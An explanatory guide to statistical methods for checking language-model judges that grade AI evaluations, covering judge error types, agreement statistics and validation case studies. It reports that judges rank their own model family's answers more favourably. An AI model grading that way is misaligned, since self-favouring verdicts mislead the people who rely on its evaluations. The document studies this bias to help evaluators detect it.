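# Statistical methods for deciding whether language-model judges can grade AI evaluations

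## What does a language-model judge do, and what kinds of error does it make?

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of tasks and grades its responses. A short program can grade some responses by comparing a multiple-choice answer with a key or running software tests on code. Open-ended tasks, such as answering a doctor's question or writing an essay, have many acceptable answers, so a person or, increasingly, another language model has to read each response. Researchers call such a model a judge, an autograder or an LLM-as-a-judge (LLM is short for large language model). Judges make mistakes, and statisticians have methods for measuring those mistakes and preventing them from distorting an evaluation's conclusions. Much of this work comes from epidemiology, where researchers have long had to use imperfect diagnostic tests to estimate how common a disease is.

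Evaluators use judges mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the UK government's AI Safety Institute (the AI Security Institute since February 2025) graded answers to hundreds of open-ended questions. It usually collected five responses to each question, typically 100 to 400 words long, and a judge graded them all. To check the judge, human experts graded a small share, typically 50 answers per question set when a new model arrived. The number of judgments can be much higher. For one study of medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 13,760 judgments, and the judge read and ranked eight answers or conversations each time.

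### What goes in and what comes out

A judge receives a prompt that contains the task, the response and grading instructions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's template has slots for a question, a marking guide and an answer. The judge's instructions are to treat the guide as exhaustive, accept synonyms, reason step by step, and then return one of four letters: C for correct, P for partially correct, I for incorrect or N for no answer. Some evaluators also supply a full reference answer. Others have the judge write its own answer before grading, as in the original instructions for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts on which a judge compares two models' responses.

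*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three judging formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. In direct assessment, it scores a single response on a numerical scale. In rubric-based evaluation, it answers yes or no to each criterion on a list. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical chat, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations. For statistical analysis, the type of number the judge produces matters more than the wording of the prompt. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists the usual types: binary (pass or fail), ordinal (such as a score from 1 to 10, where the scores are ordered but the steps between them need not be equal) and counts (such as the number of mistakes in a response).

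### Quality, the human label and the judge's score

A response's actual quality, such as whether its medical advice is sound, is distinct from the grade a person gives it (the human label) and the score the judge gives it. Only the label and the score are available as data, so in practice "judge error" means a departure from the human label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state this convention openly in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They assume that graders do not disagree, or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements, and then treat the human evaluation as the truth.

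But human annotators sometimes disagree with each other. For *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had language-processing researchers compare 400 pairs of responses. The two annotators whose work was kept gave the same verdict on 266 pairs. A judge that contradicts a human label is therefore sometimes right, but most of the methods treat the label as correct.

### Noise, bias and differential error

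In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ask whether a disagreement between a judge and a human is random or follows a pattern. The answer determines what an evaluator can do about the disagreement.

Noise is error that varies unpredictably and averages out over many responses. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts three times with the same settings, including a randomness setting of zero. The overall scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, loss or tie) between any two runs. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled in the total.

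Bias pushes scores in a consistent direction, and averaging repeated scores from the same judge does not remove it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models whose essay scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, so at least one of them missed the right score by more than 100 points. Averaging repeated calls made the scores more stable but no more accurate. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the spread among three judges was two to four times the spread of a single judge over ten reruns, so rerun noise cannot account for their disagreement.

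Differential error is judge error whose rate differs between the models or conditions being compared. It is the most harmful kind of error because it can create, hide or reverse a difference between two models. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared two customer-service agents whose true success rates, measured from the state of a database, differed by nine points. One judge ranked them in the wrong order because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect success.

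### The documented biases

**Own model family.** Judges tend to favour their own responses and those of models in the same family. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising clinicians and then rank the eight anonymous answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the judges ranked the same answers, the gap can't be explained by strong models writing better ones. The other seven judges could still be wrong, however, and the physicians' review was incomplete. Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, and most judges still passed their own failures more readily than those of unrelated models. However, *Play Favorites* (2025) found a family preference only in Claude and GPT judges, and none in Llama and Mistral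 judges.

**Length.** Judges often prefer longer responses, but so do people, and usually only the judges' excess over the human preference counts as bias. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, the preference for length was 17.3% among judges and 12.9% among humans. The preference also varies by judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded answers to nearly three times their length and found that Llama 3.3 70B strongly favoured the padded version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavoured it.

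**Position.** In a pairwise comparison, the order of the two responses can decide the winner. Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two different responses and got a different winner in 55.4% of pairs, using older open-weight judges. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the newer GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, though some other judges did so much less often. Soumik, however, showed judges two identical texts and found almost no preference for either position. The likely explanation is that a judge can rate identical texts as tied but still be swayed by order when two different responses are close in quality.

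**Style.** Judges can give formatting too much weight. Soumik showed five judges 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type). Four of the judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The gap is wide, though the human sample is small.

### A running example

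Suppose a team wants to compare two models, A and B, on tasks graded pass/fail. Humans would pass 50% of A's responses and 30% of B's if they graded them all, but the team does not know these figures. For each model, it has 200 randomly chosen responses that both humans and the judge have graded (the labelled subset) and 1,000 more that only the judge has graded.

Two numbers describe a pass/fail judge. Sensitivity is the probability that it passes a response that humans pass, and specificity is the probability that it fails a response that humans fail. Let the sensitivity be 0.90 and the specificity 0.70, for both models. Per 1,000 responses, the judge then does this:

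| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Humans would pass | 500 | 300 |
| Judge passes, out of these (90%) | 450 | 270 |
| Humans would fail | 500 | 700 |
| Judge passes, out of these (30%) | 150 | 210 |
| Judge's total passes | 600 | 480 |

The judge passes 60% of A's responses and 48% of B's. Both figures are too high, but B's is further off because B produces more bad responses that the judge can wrongly pass. As a result, the measured gap between A and B is 12 points, while the true gap is 20.

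The shrinkage follows a simple rule. If θ is the share of responses that humans would pass, then

judge's pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) = J × θ + (1 − specificity),

where J is Youden's J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a judge whose verdict carries no information and 1 for a perfect one; here it is 0.60. When the team subtracts B's rate from A's, the constant term drops out and what remains is J times the true gap: 0.60 × 20 = 12. Li gives the general result: when the error rates are equal for both models and J is positive, the judge's gap has the right sign and is never larger than the true one. The error in a single model's rate can go either way. With the same two rates, Lee and colleagues show that the judge flatters a model whose true pass rate is below 75% and undersells one above it.

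The percentages so far are what the team would see with unlimited responses. In a sample of 200 labelled responses from A, humans might by chance pass 47% or 54% instead of the true 50%. That difference is sampling error, and a confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for it. If sampling error were the only problem and the team repeated the study many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals it computed would contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is the interval's coverage.

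With the human labels alone, and A's and B's responses treated as independent samples, the team's estimate of the gap would centre on 20 points, with a margin of about 9.4 either way. With the 1,000 judge scores per model, it would centre on 12, with a margin of about 4.3. The typical interval from the judge scores, 7.7 to 16.3, is less than half as wide as the one from the human labels, but it misses the true gap of 20 points. More judge scores would narrow the interval but leave it centred on 12.

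A false positive is a finding of a difference where none exists. (Papers on judges also use the term for a single response that the judge passes and humans fail.) A team that declares a winner whenever a 95% interval excludes zero will make this error in about one in 20 comparisons of equally good models. Differential error can make this rate much higher. Suppose humans pass 50% of the responses from both A and B, but the judge's specificity is 0.70 on A and 0.60 on B, so that it passes 60% of A's responses and 65% of B's. With 1,000 responses per model, the team would wrongly declare B the winner in roughly six studies out of ten, and with 10,000, in nearly all of them.

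Assuming equal error rates on both models is optimistic. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured one judge on the biology questions of a standard exam benchmark and got a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In the running example, if the judge's specificity on B's responses fell from 0.70 to 0.50, perhaps because B states its mistakes confidently, the judge would pass 62% of B's responses, and B, the weaker model, would lead by two points.

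### Reliable enough for what?

Whether this judge is reliable enough depends on the use. If it passes a response from B, the chance that a human would pass it too is only 56% (270 out of 480), compared with 75% for A. Anyone who relies on single verdicts to flag unsafe answers or pick training examples needs a better judge.

Noise in single verdicts matters much less when estimating a model's average, but averaging does not reduce bias. In the example, the judge's 48% is a bad estimate of the true 30%. Bias does less harm when comparing two models if the judge's error rates are the same for both. The judge in the example correctly ranks A above B and gets only the size of the gap wrong. Real judges also do better at ranking systems than at giving single verdicts. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) checked five judges against human votes on nine systems. Their median agreement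 on single verdicts was 0.217, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their median rank correlation with the human ordering was 0.667, which corresponds to about six of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Yorke likewise concludes that a judge can be good enough to rank two models but not to label single prompts.

Judge scores can also be used to decide whether a whole system passes or fails, but a correct ranking may not help with that decision. If the team released any model that passed at least 40% of the tasks, it would release B based on the judge's scores, although B's true pass rate is 30%. Decisions about upgrades can go wrong in the same way. Li compared successive versions of coding agents, with software tests as the reference. The judges ranked the agents fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, but in eight cases an interval calculated from judge scores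 alone indicated an upgrade that the test results could not establish.

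## How is a judge's agreement with human graders measured?

When humans and the judge both grade pass/fail, the labelled subset fits into a two-by-two table. For model A in the running example, the 200 labelled responses would typically divide like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Humans fail | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

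Percent agreement is the share of responses on which the two grades match, here (90 + 70) / 200 = 80%. Sensitivity uses only the first row (90 / 100 = 0.90) and specificity only the second (70 / 100 = 0.70), so Youden's J is again 0.60.

The weakness of percent agreement is that two graders will agree on some responses by luck. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a task where one of two labels applies to 95% of the items. Two graders who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

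κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two graders with these pass rates would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. Humans pass 50% of A's responses and the judge passes 60%, so expected agreement is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

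### How kappa depends on the pass rate

Kappa and J are both 0.60 for model A, but they coincide only because humans pass exactly half of its responses. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the other statistics change as the pass rate changes:

| Humans pass | Judge passes | Agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (model A) | 60% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
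| 30% (model B) | 48% | 76% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 33% | 71% | 65% | 0.16 | 0.60 |

If θ is again the share that humans pass, and q is the share that the judge passes, the definition of kappa can be rearranged into

κ = 2 × J × θ(1 − θ) / [θ(1 − q) + (1 − θ)q].

As θ approaches 0, the numerator also approaches 0, but the denominator does not, because this judge still passes 30% of the bad responses. At a pass rate of 5%, 95 of every 100 responses are bad. The judge wrongly passes about 28 of those and correctly passes four or five good ones.

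The kappa of 0.16 fairly describes how far anyone could trust a single verdict on that set of responses. But someone comparing kappas from two datasets, or from two models, can mistake a difference in pass rates for a difference in the judge. Percent agreement is more misleading. A judge that failed every response without reading it would have a kappa and a J of 0, but at a 5% pass rate it would agree with humans 95% of the time, compared with 71% for the judge in the example.

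### Which statistic should decide between two judges?

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for J when the judge will be used to compare how often models do something, such as pass a task or break a safety rule. Their main reason is the shrinkage rule from the running example, by which a higher J leaves more of the true gap between two models in the judge's scores. J also stays the same when the mix of good and bad responses in the labelled subset changes, and when someone swaps which label counts as "positive". F1, a popular measure in machine learning, has neither property and doesn't count the responses that the judge correctly fails. For reporting, they recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J, but 0.80 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50 is more familiar to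 most readers than a J of 0.60.

In one of their examples, two judges look for safety violations, which occur in 8.3% of 1,000 responses. The first judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and the second has 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge has higher accuracy (another name for percent agreement), 0.90 to 0.85, and a higher F1, because most responses are harmless and it raises fewer false alarms. The first judge has a higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is higher for the second judge, 0.42 to 0.38.

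In 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking five models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing, whereas real judges rarely are. It did not include kappa or correlation.

J measures how much of a gap survives in the judge's scores, but not how noisy those scores are. In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, the behaviour occurs in 20% of responses. A lenient judge catches 25% of these cases with a few false alarms (J = 0.225), and a strict judge catches 20% with none (J = 0.20). They prefer the lenient judge, but it flags 7% of all responses while the strict one flags 4%, and a rate of 7% varies more from sample to sample. Their counts imply that the lenient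 judge would need about a third more responses than the strict one to detect the same small difference between two models. The correlation between human and judge verdicts reflects both the preserved gap and the noise, and it is higher for the strict judge (0.41) than for the lenient one (0.35).

J is therefore the better measure to carry from one dataset to another, while correlation, calculated at the evaluation's own pass rate, is more useful for estimating how many responses a team needs. Collot and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their limitations, noting that statistical correction saves labels only if the judge correlates highly with the truth. They also assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every model, but Fiedler's measurements show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

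### Scores with more than two levels

Many judges score on a scale. Suppose humans give four responses 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and the judge gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The judge has the order and the spacing exactly right, but every score is two points too high. The common agreement statistics give widely different results for this judge.

Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, is 1. Adding a constant to every score or stretching the scale doesn't change it. Spearman correlation, which is Pearson correlation applied to ranks, is also 1 and would stay there under any change to the scores that kept their order.

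Weighted kappa extends Cohen's kappa to ordered grades, so that a near miss costs less than a large one:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected from unrelated scores)

The penalty is usually the distance between the two grades or its square. With squared distances, the observed penalty here is 4 and the expected penalty is 14, so weighted kappa is 1 − 4/14, or about 0.71.

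Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but it calculates expected disagreement from all graders' pooled scores. It works with any number of graders and with missing grades, and its measure of distance can be matched to the type of data: all mismatches equal for unordered categories, ranks for ordinal scores, and squared differences for numerical ones. Haldar and Hockenmaier chose it for these reasons. In the example, alpha is also 0.71.

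The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between graders + leftover variance)

This version, called ICC(2,1), counts the judge's extra two points as variance between graders and comes to 0.77. Another version, ICC(3,1), leaves out the variance between graders, so the judge again gets a perfect score of 1. Because the two versions can differ this much, readers need to know which one a paper reports.

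| Statistic | Data it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Agreement by luck |
| J, balanced accuracy | Pass/fail, with humans as the reference | Whether the errors are wrong passes or wrong fails; noise in the judge's pass rate |
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders, categories | Whether a low value comes from the judge or the pass rate |
| Weighted kappa | Two graders, ordered grades | The direction of errors |
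| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of graders, any scale, gaps allowed | Which grader is off, and in which direction |
| ICC | Numerical scores, two or more graders | A constant shift, in the ICC(3,1) version |
| Pearson correlation | Numerical scores | A constant shift or a stretched scale |
| Spearman correlation | Ordered or numerical scores | Any distortion that keeps the order |

Correlations and ICCs have a problem similar to the pass-rate problem. If the labelled subset contains only middling responses, their true quality varies little, so a judge gets a lower value than it would on a mixed set, even if it makes the same errors.

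Constant shifts are common in practice. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe how the AI Security Institute used a judge to score laboratory instructions from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as "feasible". The judge's scores correlated strongly with those of experts. But when experts regraded a small set of solutions that the judge had called feasible, they lowered the grade of more than 70% of them, often because the judge had been lenient about a detail that the rubric required. Because this check covered only solutions the judge had passed, it was bound to find mostly over-scoring, but a correlation would not have revealed the over-scoring at all.

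Correlation does not show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall, so it should be reported with two averages: the mean absolute error, which is the typical size of the difference between judge and human, and the mean signed difference, which shows its direction. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports both for two small open-weight judges that scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. On average, LLaMA-3-8B scored answers 23.0 points too high and Qwen2.5-7B 9.5 points too high. Their Pearson correlations with the human average were also low, at 0.275 and 0.340 respectively, so the judges ordered the answers poorly as well as scoring them too high.

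### Agreement with itself

A judge can also give different grades to the same response when it grades it more than once. Self-consistency, or intra-rater reliability, is the agreement among these repeated grades when the prompt and settings stay the same. Any of the statistics above can measure it if each run is treated as a separate grader.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each. When the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, alpha across the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they compared chatbot conversations, alpha was lower, between 0.27 and 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

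Newer judges are more consistent across repeated runs, though this varies by model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had two current models each grade 52 AI-written research papers four times against detailed rubrics. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Consistency is difficult here because the judge has to check each paper against its code and logs, and because four matching grades are harder to achieve than two.

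High self-consistency doesn't show that a judge's grades are right. Tiwari's two judges returned exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers, yet both correlated weakly with human graders. The study's nine human annotators correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them can't explain the judges' weak correlation with them. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost perfectly repeatable, with an ICC(3,1) of 0.977 over three runs, but alpha between the study's two judges was 0.627.

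A team can make a judge more self-consistent while making it slightly less accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off random sampling, so that each judge always gave the same answer, balanced accuracy on the summary task fell from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen 3 and from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama 3.1. When they kept random sampling and took the majority answer from three runs, balanced accuracy rose to 80.6% for Qwen 3 and 61.4% for Llama 3.1.

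If a single grading has an ICC of r, the average of k gradings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. A single grading had an ICC of 0.748, and the formula gives 5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937 for the average of five, which matches the reported value. Papers sometimes report only the higher figure, which applies to a judge that grades each response five times and does not measure bias.

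### Putting an interval on the statistic

An agreement statistic is an estimate from a sample, and often a small one. For kappa, an approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n) / (1 − expected agreement),

where n is the number of labelled responses. For model A, this is 0.11, so the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.71. On the verbal scale that many papers use, that covers both "moderate" and "substantial" agreement.

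The more common method is the bootstrap, which works for any of these statistics. The analyst draws n responses at random from the labelled subset, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst keeps each response's human and judge grades together and recomputes the statistic, then repeats the procedure a few thousand times and takes the range covering the middle 95% of the results.

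Resampling has to match how the data arose. If several responses answer the same question, they tend to be similarly easy or hard to grade, so the analyst should resample whole questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues did the equivalent by resampling whole source papers, and their interval for GPT-6 Astra's 86.5% runs from 78.8% to 94.1%. Tiwari had three answers to each of 100 questions but resampled individual answers, so the interval of 0.145 to 0.405 around the correlation of 0.275 is probably too narrow.

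The bootstrap also fails when a sample contains no errors. GPT-6 Astra's four runs agreed on all 52 papers about whether each met the first two of the study's three conditions, so the bootstrap interval for their agreement rate is 100% to 100%. According to the study, this guarantees nothing about new papers. An exact calculation for 52 matches out of 52 gives a lower limit of about 93%, even if the papers are treated as independent.

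The pass rate doesn't affect J's value, but it does affect how precisely J can be estimated. With 200 labels and a pass rate of 50%, the margin on J in the running example is about 0.11. At a pass rate of 5%, only ten of the 200 responses are good, so sensitivity has to be estimated from those ten, and the margin grows to about 0.20. Fiedler's intervals on the biology questions were similarly wide. The J of 0.09 had an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge's verdicts on that model may have carried no information.

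### How well do humans agree with each other?

Whether a kappa of 0.55 is poor depends on the task, because people disagree more on some tasks than on others. A judge at 0.55 is close to the best anyone could expect if two careful people reach only 0.65 with each other, but far from it if they reach 0.90. Human-human agreement is therefore a better yardstick than fixed thresholds such as 0.8, which also don't account for the pass rate.

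However, the human agreement used as a benchmark for a judge can change. In a collection of graded news summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier used, agreement among the experts was 0.41 in their first round of grading and 0.71 in their second. A judge that looked as good as an expert after the first round might have looked much worse after the second, even if the judge had not changed.

A judge's agreement with humans should also be measured in the same way as humans' agreement with each other. The majority verdict of three people is less noisy than one person's, so a judge will usually agree with the majority more than with an individual. Comparing judge-majority agreement with agreement between pairs of humans therefore slightly overstates how well the judge does relative to humans.

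### Validation of a pass/fail judge: SciIntBench

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 language models would help with research misconduct, such as inventing data. Each of the 270 scenarios was worded as four requests for misconduct, ranging from overt to covert, and one harmless request. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, decided whether each of the 21,600 responses complied or refused.

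To validate the judges, three people independently graded 1,000 responses using the same rubric as the judges. The sample included 200 responses from each wording and was balanced across models and topics. Three responses were failed generations, which left 997 with three human labels each. GPT-5.5 matched the human majority on 90.8% of them (kappa 0.857). Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 91.5% of the 973 for which it returned a usable verdict (kappa 0.868). Kappas between pairs of people ranged from 0.852 to 0.894. Between a judge and a single person, the comparable range was 0.804 to 0.922, so the judges agreed with the people about as closely as the people agreed with each other.

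The overall kappas are probably somewhat inflated. An agreement of 90.8% and a kappa of 0.857 imply a chance agreement of about 36%, but two graders who use two categories at similar rates can't have a chance agreement much below 50%. The calculation probably treated the labels for harmless requests as separate categories from the labels for misconduct requests, although no grader could confuse the two. On the misconduct requests alone, GPT-5.5 matched the majority 88.7% of the time. The models refused about half of these requests, so GPT-5.5's kappa on them would be around 0.77. The human kappas appear to be inflated in the same way, so the comparison between judges and humans still holds.

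The breakdown by wording is more informative than the total:

| Wording | GPT-5.5: agreement | GPT-5.5: kappa | Claude Opus 4.7: kappa | Three humans: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 87.5% | 0.616 | 0.594 | 0.618 |
| Overt | 93.0% | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.898 |
| Covert | 77.7% | 0.545 | 0.527 | 0.657 |
| Most covert | 96.5% | 0.910 | 0.934 | 0.898 |
| Harmless | 99.0% | 0.870 | 0.792 | 0.839 |

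(The human column uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more graders.)

Agreement was lowest on the covert requests for both people and judges. Judges also fell furthest below humans on these requests, but with 197 responses, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's 0.545 is about 0.12, wide enough to include the human figure. Surprisingly, the most covert requests produced little disagreement. They ask for a concrete product, such as a finished table, while the covert ones often ask how to present something, and it may be easier to see whether a model has produced a table.

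The harmless requests show how the pass rate affects kappa in real data. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with humans on 98.5% of the harmless requests and 97.4% of the most covert ones, but its kappa was lower on the harmless requests (0.792 compared with 0.934). Models almost never refused a harmless request, so the agreement expected by chance was very high, and two or three mismatches were enough to pull kappa down.

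### Validation of a scoring judge: RAND

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tests whether a judge could replace cheaper human graders, using experts as the reference. The study used four sets of expert-graded responses: 235 school essays, 48 answers about specialised biology, 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 responses to harmful requests. The researchers measured mean absolute error as a fraction of the scoring scale, with bootstrap intervals, for five models and several ways of prompting them.

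The simplest method, one prompt containing the whole rubric, generally did best. With this method, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.134 on the essays, 0.120 on the biology answers, 0.098 on the harmful requests and 0.038 on the DNA records. On the essays' scale of 1 to 6, an error of 0.134 is about two-thirds of a point.

The non-expert human graders were three administrative assistants, who graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants, who graded all 48 biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' on the essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, which was not. Without that adjustment, the biology difference would have been 5.3 points and significant, so with only three people per task, the result depends heavily on which people were chosen.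 Dev and colleagues estimate that the judge cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders, but they call the comparison a small, preliminary pilot. The models they tested are also well behind current ones, so the results are weak evidence about the best judge available now.

Their results also show a weakness of mean absolute error, which has no correction for chance. When software automatically rewrote the prompts for the DNA task, four different models all had an error of exactly 0.188, most plausibly because all four gave every record the same score. That error could pass for decent grading on a scale of 0 to 6. A correlation or an ICC would have revealed the problem, because scores that never vary can't reflect differences in quality.

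## Does high agreement with humans make a judge's results trustworthy?

A judge with a high kappa makes few errors, but those errors may still fall unevenly across the models being compared. Researchers who report a high kappa and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them are assuming that the errors fall evenly. If they don't, even a very accurate judge can score two equally good models differently.

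Suppose humans would pass exactly half of the responses from each of two new models, C and D. The judge is excellent on C, but it wrongly passes more of D's bad responses:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Judge passes | 50% | 54.5% |
| Agreement | 97% | 92.5% |
| Kappa | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Across both models, the judge agrees with humans on 94.75% of responses. The agreement expected by chance is 50%, so the pooled kappa is (0.9475 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.90. Anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect" on the usual verbal scale, yet the judge still puts D 4.5 points ahead of C.

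When two models have the same true pass rate θ, the false gap is

false gap = θ × (sensitivity on D − sensitivity on C) + (1 − θ) × (specificity on C − specificity on D),

which here is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. Only differences between the models enter this formula, so the judge's overall quality has no direct effect. A poor judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60 on both models would have a kappa of only 0.20, but it would pass 50% of each model's responses and report no gap at all.

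### Why more judge scores make a false finding look more certain

The table below shows how the comparison of C and D changes as the team collects more judge scores. The last column gives the share of studies in which the team would wrongly declare a winner.

| Responses per model | Typical 95% interval for D's lead | Gap in standard errors | Studies with a false winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −5.3 to 14.3 points | 0.9 | 15% |
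| 1,000 | 0.1 to 8.9 points | 2.0 | 52% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 to 6.5 points | 4.5 | over 99% |
| 20,000 | 3.5 to 5.5 points | 9.0 | nearly 100% |

A standard error measures how much the judge's pass rate would move if the team drew a different sample of responses. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but the 4.5 points of judge error stay the same. At 5,000 responses per model, a standard test gives a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the judge passed both models equally often) of about 0.000007. The test correctly shows that the judge passes C and D at different rates, but it doesn't show that humans would.

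With 200 labelled responses per model, the pooled kappa would be about 0.90, give or take 0.04, which would not reveal the problem. If the team split the same labels by model, it would compare a specificity of 0.97 with one of 0.88, each estimated from about 100 bad responses. Splitting by model is the right check, but the difference would fail to reach statistical significance in roughly one study out of three.

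False gaps of this size occur with real judges. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with an answer key, so their true accuracies were known. On the maths questions the models were 0.3 points apart, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, showed a 4.6-point gap in the opposite direction. The judge's J was 0.40 on one model and 0.52 on the other, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.25 to 0.02, so a test for unequal error rates would have been inconclusive. Fiedler warns that even when a judge's J looks similar on both models, a small remaining bias can create an apparent winner when the models are nearly tied.

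### Reversed and hidden differences

In the running example, the judge reverses the order of A and B if its specificity on B falls from 0.70 to 0.50, because it then passes half of B's bad responses as well as 90% of the good ones:

0.90 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62.

B now leads 62% to 60%, although humans would put A 20 points ahead. The order flips when the specificity on B drops below about 0.53. With 1,000 judge scores per model, the two-point lead would usually be treated as a tie. With 10,000, it would be about 2.9 standard errors from zero, and the team would probably report that B is better.

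This judge's agreement with humans is mediocre (a pooled kappa of 0.44), so a careful team might distrust it. But a judge with high agreement can also reverse a gap, if the gap is smaller. If humans passed 53% of C's responses and 50% of D's, the judge from the first example would pass 52.8% of C's and 54.5% of D's, putting D ahead even though its pooled kappa would be about 0.90.

Differential error can also hide a real difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a language model writes feedback on 60 practice job interviews, with and without instructions to write plainly. The instructions improve the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but they also shorten it, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. The judge's scores showed a difference of −0.08 points (interval −1.15 to 0.98), even though its ICC(2,1)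 with the human grades was 0.83 on the labelled subset of 15 items per version. Using those labels to correct the comparison changed the estimate to 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). With so few labels, the correction does not always work. Over 60 repetitions with fresh random data, it changed the verdict about 63% of the time.

### False positives in simulation

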